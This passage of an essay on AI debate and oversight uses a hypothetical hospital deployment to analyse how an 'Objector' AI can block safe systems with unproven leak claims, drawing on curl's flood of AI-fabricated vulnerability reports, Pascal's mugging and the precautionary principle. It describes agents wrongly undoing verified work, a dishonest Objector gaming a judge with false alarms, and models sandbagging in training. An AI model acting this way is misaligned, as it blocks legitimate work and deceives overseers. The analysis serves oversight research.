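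In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate for an error on a website. There was no replacement, so removing the certificate would cut off every secure connection to the site. Three models kept the certificate and asked its provider to check it. GPT-5.6-Sol removed it despite acknowledging the problem.

Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60% (MiniMax-M2.7). Stronger models often did so after finding the records that supported the work. This is worrying for an overseer who hopes that a capable judge will reject an unproven existence claim.

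Mao and colleagues also told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check themselves, a rule much like the witness rule. For the two models tested, this cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the action cut the share to 12%. But every accusation in the study was false, so these figures don't show how many true accusations the rules would have rejected.

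Adding more critics doesn't always help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to find fault, unanimously agreed that a flaw existed in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that it didn't.

Debate can also reduce false alarms. In *MADRA* (2025), several agents discussed whether a simulated household robot should refuse a task because it was dangerous. Over the first two rounds, they rejected more of the unsafe tasks and fewer of the safe ones. But these agents were working together to find the right answer, and none of them gained anything from a refusal.

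### Reports about curl

The best record of the harm unsupported claims do in practice comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on perhaps thirty billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In April 2019, curl began paying people who used a platform called HackerOne to report security vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

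Curl's bug bounty had received 415 reports by January 2024, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024). Of these, 64 (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds described neither.

Stenberg describes a report from 28 December 2023 in which someone claimed that curl could write past the end of a block of memory. It was in good English and included a proposed fix. The reporter hadn't shown that the flaw existed, so Stenberg had to look for it himself. He read the code three times, couldn't find the flaw and asked where it was. After several more questions and a series of made-up answers, he closed the report that afternoon.

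AI-generated reports of nonexistent security flaws became much more common in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. curl was getting about two reports a week, but eight had arrived in the week before he wrote. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours.

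That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. One in 20 reports described a real vulnerability, so the team worked 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

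In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 16 January 2026 that some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The reward programme ended on 31 January, having paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained that he hoped ending the payments would remove the incentive to make things up.

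### Better reports, and far more of them

The number of reports fell at first, but the missing reward may not have been the only reason, because curl had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub's reporting tools suited curl poorly, and it went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, slop was no longer a problem by April 2026, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and almost all still involved AI. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that the main reason for the change was better tools, since many other projects had seen it too.

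Good reports still take time to read. By May, curl was getting more than one a day. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg later wrote that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October, about ten a day arrived for a while, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides for a talk that month, estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work and notes that better reports take longer to assess.

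The team changed its procedure again on 26 October. Reporters now have to post less serious vulnerabilities publicly, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this won't reduce the work per report but hopes that more people will share it. He also accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

### What a demonstration proves

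Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, a program or script that makes the flaw appear. *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) explains that the team needs one anyway, so a reporter who leaves it out passes that work to the team. Reproducers used to be hard to write, but by October 2026, AI tools could often produce a good one after "a prompt or two" (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026).

A serious warning can be much quicker to confirm if it comes with a way to reproduce the problem. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete setup for triggering it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

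But the demonstration only helps if someone runs it. Stenberg's slides describe an older report that contained a crash, the contents of the processor's registers and a debugger session. The reporter, or their AI model, had made up all of it. So the hospital's judge should send the Objector's message to the system, and never rely on a transcript from the Objector.

Even a real demonstration may prove less than the reporter says. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five of them (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described.

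Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only five described the kind of problem they claimed to. Many reports to curl involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The same thing could happen at the hospital if an Objector produced a message that makes the system reply in the wrong language and called it a safety failure. To prevent this, both sides should agree before the debate on what counts as harm. The curl team has written guidelines for this but still has to argue about individual cases.

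Requiring a reproducer also does little to limit the number of reports once reproducers are easy to make. Several maintainers needed days to judge forty-five reports with working examples, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. The number of reports is less of a problem in a debate over one deployment, because one confirmed leak is enough to keep the system off.

### Fees and caps

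curl provides no direct evidence about deposits, because it never charged anyone. People often suggested a fee that reporters would get back if they were right. Stenberg thought that handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Deposits in points would avoid the trouble with payments, but they could still silence honest Objectors.

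Removing the reward takes away the profit from a successful report but, unlike a fee, does not make a false report cost its author anything. It also has no effect on anyone with a motive other than money, such as an Objector that wants the block.

curl did introduce a cap, though on proposed code changes rather than on vulnerability reports. In October, after a steep rise in changes written with AI, it cut the number that each contributor may have open at once to two. Stenberg wanted contributors to get each change right before they sent more.

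A limit per person doesn't limit the number of people, though. The hospital is better placed than curl because it decides how many Objectors take part and can count the claims of all their copies together.

### An experiment with an Objector that wants the block

To test the deliberate strategy, researchers would need systems they know to be safe. They could build small message-sorting systems that accept only 1,024 different messages, run every message through each system, and then plant a leak in half of the systems. A judge with time for only ten tests would listen to a debate about each system and decide whether to switch it on.

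The researchers would train one Objector to help the judge reach the right verdict and another to get as many systems blocked as possible. A simple starting point is a prompt in *RedDebate* (2025) that tells a debater to reject another agent's answers whether or not they are correct, and to point out even speculative flaws. Prompting only shows how well a model carries out the strategy on request, while training would show whether a model that earns points for blocks discovers bare existence claims by itself.

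Both Objectors would then debate under several sets of rules. One would allow bare existence claims, while the others would require a witness or a deposit, or limit the number of claims. For each set, the researchers would count the safe systems the judge blocked, the leaking systems it switched on and the hours it spent.

They should also vary what the honest Objector knows. In some debates it would have the leaking message. In others it would know only which group of messages contains the leak, or would have seen someone plant the leak without learning where. Comparing these debates would show how many true warnings are lost under each rule. The studies of false accusations and code review can't show this.

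The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose one rule leads the judge to block 12% of safe systems and another leads it to block 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 350 safe systems under each rule, ten times the number of correct patches that Shen and colleagues had.

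## What should an overseer do while the claim stays open?

The hospital can't wait for such an experiment, because it has only a month to decide.

Let *p* be the probability that the system has a serious leak, *L* the loss if the hospital switches on a leaking system, and *C* the loss from going without the system. Switching it on costs *pL* on average and keeping it off costs *C*, so the hospital should keep it off when

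*p* > *C*/*L*

If *C* is 5 and *L* is 100, to use invented figures again, the threshold is 5%.

*C* has to include harm that the system would have prevented, such as urgent messages that staff read too late. For a tool that monitors other AI systems, *C* might be 30. The hospital should then use the tool unless the chance of serious harm is above 30%.

A pause sacrifices less than giving up the system for good. But if the hospital learns nothing and repairs nothing during the pause, it will face the same choice afterwards, with the same probability and the same stakes.

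### What a bare warning is worth

Suppose 1% of the systems that reach this stage have a serious leak. An honest Objector warns about 90% of the leaking systems and, by mistake, about 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 leak and 9,900 are safe, so the Objector gives 90 true warnings and 495 false ones. A system it warns about therefore has about a 15% chance of leaking, which is well above the threshold, so the hospital should keep the system off even though the warning is probably wrong.

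Now suppose the Objector is as likely to be dishonest as honest, a dishonest Objector warns about every system, and the hospital can't tell which kind it has. Over 10,000 systems, the hospital can expect 95 true warnings and about 5,200 false ones. A system that draws a warning therefore has only a 1.8% chance of leaking, so the hospital should switch it on.

Neither the dishonest Objector nor the honest one can now block anything. Without any Objector, the hospital switches on all 10,000 systems and has 100 leaks, each a loss of 100, for a total loss of 10,000. With an Objector it knows to be honest, it loses 2,925 by keeping 585 systems off and 1,000 from ten missed leaks, for a total of 3,925. When half the Objectors are dishonest, the hospital does best to ignore every warning, which brings its losses back up to 10,000. If it obeyed every warning, it would lose about 27,000.

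With these figures, bare warnings stop being worth obeying once only about 13% of Objectors are dishonest and warn about everything. Silence is still informative, because only honest Objectors are ever silent. If no warning comes, the chance of a leak is about 0.1%, whatever the share of dishonest Objectors.

To raise the probability from 1% to 5%, a warning must be about 5.2 times as likely for a leaking system as for a safe one. This ratio is 18 for the honest Objector and 1.8 for the mixture. An overseer can estimate the ratio from an Objector's record on systems whose faults are known. Opus's record at medium effort in the code reviews by Shen and colleagues gives a ratio of about 9, which would raise the probability to about 8.5%. But the sample was small, and if Opus's true false-alarm rate is 19%, the ratio is only 2.8, which is too low to reach 5%. A good record is also weak evidence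 about an Objector that is honest until it meets a system it wants to block.

### An Objector that keeps raising the stakes

An Objector that can't make its claim more probable can still claim a larger loss. If it says that the hidden message would cause a loss of 500 trillion units instead of 100 units, the hospital's threshold falls from 5% to one in 100 trillion. Few people would be confident enough to put the probability of such a message below that.

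Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) presents it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to reward Pascal tomorrow in return for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

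The problem is named after *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. A few symbols can describe a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He had no satisfactory solution, but wondered whether he was resisting being exploited by arguments that "anyone could make".

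That suspicion is helpful in a debate. If an Objector can make the same claim about any system, hearing it gives almost no evidence about this one. Anyone who lets such tiny probabilities decide would have had to keep this system and every other system off before the Objector spoke.

One reply is that bigger promises are less credible. Bostrom's Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object. If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, making a claim bigger never makes it more persuasive. Robin Hanson suggested building such a discount into the probabilities. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could also penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously.

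Another reply works only against threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail has nothing to fear from a mugger's threats. But the Objector is warning of a leak, not threatening to cause one, and a hospital that committed to ignoring all warnings of great harm would also ignore the true ones.

The hospital can instead work out the worst plausible loss before the debate, based on what the system can do. If the system can only read messages, look up records and set an urgency level, the worst outcomes are a leak of every record and missed emergencies. An Objector that alleges something worse would have to explain how the system could cause it, for example through a network connection the developer forgot to list. Engineers can check for that connection even if nobody can find the message.

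In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value when he plans for future muggings. The same advice applies to a hospital that multiplies a probability of one in 10 quadrillion by a huge loss, since its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

An overseer still should not dismiss every warning of catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes misuse the term "Pascal's mugging" for any case with high stakes. A mugging also requires a very small probability, so a 15% chance of catastrophe doesn't qualify and is an ordinary reason to stop.

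### Better safe than sorry?

A hospital that keeps the system off until somebody refutes the claim is applying a strong form of the precautionary principle. The principle comes from environmental and health policy, and it recommends acting against a possible harm before science has established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

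*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports that the philosopher Neil Manson split all precautionary principles into three parts: a kind of damage, a required level of knowledge about its cause, and a remedy. In Manson's "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the required level of knowledge is mere possibility. Any claim of catastrophe that nobody can refute meets that standard, so an Objector would win every debate under it.

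Manson makes the same objection that critics make to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe only out of caution. A precaution might also lead to catastrophe. The Proponent could say that if the system stays off, staff will overlook a message from the first patient in a deadly epidemic. Nobody can rule that out either, so the principle forbids both switching the system on and leaving it off.

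Sunstein (2002) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary risks. *The Paralyzing Principle* criticizes a version of the precautionary principle that demands regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from the sick. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Even spending money can lead to deaths, because it can leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

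Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how uncertain the balance can be. A stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year. The old limit might be killing over 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, so the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. At $50 million per death, it would cause about four. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) concludes that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all".

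Sunstein also notes that people use the precautionary principle strategically. For instance, European farmers appeal to it to keep out American competitors, who rely more on genetically modified crops. An Objector that appealed to precaution to block a rival model would be doing much the same.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that critics have misread it. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) say that it demands action without full scientific certainty, but only when there is some particular evidence of a hazard. They found no authoritative version that demands action without such evidence. They suggest stating how much evidence is enough, for example "strong scientific evidence", and ignoring risks below a minimum probability. Their example is a food colouring with a one in 10¹⁹ lifetime chance of causing cancer. To ignore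 a risk on this basis, someone only has to know that it is below the minimum, which is easier than estimating it.

Ignoring risks below a minimum probability would protect the hospital from the mugger, but the hospital has to compare the right probability with that minimum. For a planted trigger, that is the chance that someone will use it, not the tiny chance that a random message will set it off. Small risks can also add up. If a system has 10,000 independent possible dangers, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 10%.

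Neither side would let a bare existence claim from an unknown source block the system. Sunstein accepts that even the strong principle needs some scientific plausibility, and that it isn't enough for "someone, somewhere" to call a risk serious. Both sides would still have to decide whether an Objector's word counts as evidence, which depends on the Objector's record. The hospital also can't simply demand very strong evidence because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, a principle that requires too much evidence no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

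Some defenders would avoid probabilities altogether and use maximin, a rule that chooses the option with the best worst case. For the hospital, the worst case is a loss of 100 with the system on and 5 with it off, so maximin keeps the system off however unlikely the leak is. Any claim that stays possible is enough for the Objector to win. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Stephen Gardiner would therefore use the rule only under four conditions:

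1. Probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

The hospital case fails the second condition if faster sorting would save lives, and an unsupported claim may fail the fourth. Maximin fits better when a system could do terrible harm and would add little to what people already have.

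Precaution is hard to turn into an exact rule even when the Objector is honest. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. The results show how difficult it is to combine these versions with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, such as the one the hospital makes whenever it switches anything on.

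### Between release and shutdown

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution, of which keeping the system off is the most drastic. The hospital could make a leak less likely by sending messages in mixed languages to a nurse instead of the system. It could make a leak less harmful by letting the system see only the record of the patient who wrote the message. It could also arrange in advance to warn and compensate patients if a leak happens.

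Rerouting risky messages to a person is easier when the claim is specific. If the Objector claims that some message mixing languages causes a leak, and one message in 200 mixes languages, a nurse can read those and the system can handle the rest. If the claim is only that "some message causes a leak", the hospital can't tell which messages to reroute. An Objector that wants to block the deployment therefore has a reason to stay vague, which is a reason for the hospital to give vague claims less weight.

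Suppose a limited release gives up benefits worth 2 and reduces the loss from a leak from 100 to 10. The average costs are then:

| Chance of a leak | Full release | Limited release | System off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 15% | 15 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 40 | 6 | 5 |

Limited release has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 2.2% and 30%. In that range, the hospital can take the honest Objector's warning seriously without giving up the system, and it loses 2 instead of 5 if the warning is a false alarm.

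Monitoring can reduce the loss further if someone notices the first leak and switches the system off. It works well against a fault that affects many messages and does a little harm each time. It does much less against a planted trigger, because an attacker can wait until the limits are gone and then take everything in one message. A month of limited release with no detected leak is therefore good evidence against such a fault but almost none against a trigger.

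The hospital could also pay for a search with a deadline. Suppose the warning comes from an Objector it knows to be honest, so the chance of a leak is 15%. A search costs 1, including the delay, and finds an existing leak nine times out of ten. If it finds one, the hospital keeps the system off. If it doesn't, the chance of a leak falls to about 1.8% and the hospital switches the system on. This plan costs about 3.2 on average, compared with 5 for keeping the system off straight away. But if the search would find an existing leak less than about 78% of the time, as with a 128-bit trigger, the hospital does better to keep the system off without searching.

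After the deadline, the hospital acts on whatever probability the claim still has, even if nobody has refuted it. The strategy depends on four conditions, and this removes the one that keeps the system out of use while a claim is unresolved. The budget has to cover the whole system rather than each claim, because otherwise five searches in a row would harm the hospital as much as giving up the system.

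A second Objector can be more useful than a search. If the first Objector is honest and an equally good, independent second one also warns, the chance of a leak rises from 15% to 77%. If the second stays silent, the chance falls to 1.9%. Even when each Objector has a 50% chance of being dishonest, three independent warnings raise the chance of a leak to 5.6%, just over the threshold, and a single silent Objector lowers it sharply.

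These sums fail if the Objectors are copies of one model, since copies may be dishonest together or share a blind spot. When the 80-odd agents all agreed on a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, each additional agreement added little evidence. The hospital should look for a second Objector from another developer, keep it from seeing the first one's claim, and make sure it gains nothing from a block.

### A better plan that nobody can name

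The other kind of claim is that a better plan exists. Even a proof of this may be of little use, as the game Chomp illustrates. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-left square is poisoned. They take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

On any bar with more than one square, the first player can always win. The game is finite and has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second. The first player could begin by eating only the bottom-right square, and the second would have some winning reply. But that reply, played as an opening move, would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with it and reached the same winning position. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy.

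The proof doesn't show which square to eat. Plus' *Maths in a minute* explains that a computer can find the answer for a small bar by working through all the moves, and that people know strategies for some special shapes. On a square bar, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answering each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. IMSc's *The Game of Chomp* describes the general strategy as an open question, and a thesis by el Guermat (2026) extends the known strategies to further cases.

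Even naming the right opening move would not give the judge a witness that is quick to check, because the move is good only if it beats every reply. Bodwin and Grossman place this kind of proof in PSPACE, outside the search problems whose answers are quick to check. Debate can still handle it in theory, since the opponent could try to refute the move by playing on.

Knowing that the first player can win a game helps someone decide whether to go first, but it doesn't tell them which moves to make. Similarly, if the hospital knows only that a danger exists, it can still avoid it by leaving the system off, but it can't carry out a timetable without knowing what the timetable is. And since people can improve almost any plan, an Objector who says "there is a better one" will nearly always be right.

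What matters is the chance of finding the plan. Let *f* be the probability that a further search finds it, *G* the gain and *D* the cost of the delay. The hospital should search on only if

*fG* > *D*

A search with a 5% chance of gaining 20 is worth 1 on average, which doesn't justify a delay that loses 3. The chance would have to be above 15%, or the gain above 60. A proof that the better plan exists doesn't change this unless it also makes the plan easier to find. Duality can make the search unnecessary if it shows that no timetable could improve on the current one by more than 3.

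Each failed search also makes the next one less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hospital's planners are able to find the plan at all, and that if they are, each month of work has a 40% chance of finding it. The first month has a 20% chance of success, worth 4, which is more than the month's cost of 3. If it fails, the next month's chance is 15%, which only breaks even. After two failures the chance is below 11%, and the planners should stop. An Objector that says "you simply haven't looked hard enough" after every failure is asking them to ignore this evidence.

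Often the hospital can use the current timetable while someone looks for a better one. *D* is then only the planners' time and the trouble of switching later. If *D* is 0.5, a 5% chance of gaining 20 is worth pursuing, but it isn't a reason to block the current plan. Waiting makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as where to build a new wing.

### Few errors on average, or none today

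UK AISI's safety case sketch is the most detailed account of how debate could support a decision to use an AI system. In a summary, UK AISI says debate can limit the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, provided the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. Continued training while the system is in use is supposed to keep that share low.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four steps: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers except in a small share of cases, that share stays below a limit *ε* during use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

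The last step depends on low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let *m* be the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions between training updates and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most *mk*√*T*, ignoring constant factors. If the trained system still errs in a share *ε*′ of cases, this limit rises by *mε*′*T*. With *m* = 1, *k* = 10, *ε*′ = 1% and a million decisions, both terms equal 10,000, so the average loss is at most about 0.02 per decision.

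For a single decision, *T* is 1 and the limit is *mk*, which is at least as large as the worst possible loss, so the guarantee is useless. A limit on the average still allows the errors to fall where they do the most harm. If an Objector takes part in 10,000 debates and only 50 concern monitoring tools, it could lie in all 50 and still have an error rate of 0.5%.

In its sketch, UK AISI assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, in case errors fall in the worst places. It then argues that sabotaging the research would take some number *Z* of bad actions, more than the agent can manage before the reset. But an Objector needs only one successful false alarm to keep one safe system switched off, so *Z* is 1 in that case.

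False alarms matter much less in the sketch's own setting. The developers use a paper only if it passes all of *n* debates. If a critic wrongly persuades the judge in 5% of debates, independently each time, a sound paper passes ten debates only about 60% of the time. But when a paper is rejected, the developers lose one run of the data centre and can order another. The sketch also counts prover-estimator debate as safe when it returns no answer to an unstable question. The hospital can't order another run so easily, and if it treats "no answer" as a reason to keep the system off, the Objector has blocked the deployment.

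Continued training may not correct the Objector either. The training signal comes from the debates, so if the judge accepts a false alarm that nobody refutes, training rewards the Objector for raising it.

UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. In particular, nobody knows how to show that a model isn't holding back in training by avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. For high-stakes uses, one of AISI's ideas is to check candidate actions before the system carries out any of them.

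The hospital could also lower the stakes of each decision by imposing a hold that lapses after a week unless the Objector brings new evidence, instead of blocking the system until further notice. A mistaken hold would then delay the system by one week unless the judge renewed it. If the judge renewed 5% of mistaken holds, independently each time, a false alarm would rarely last a month. But an Objector that fooled the judge once may well do so again with the same trick, so a different judge should decide on each renewal.
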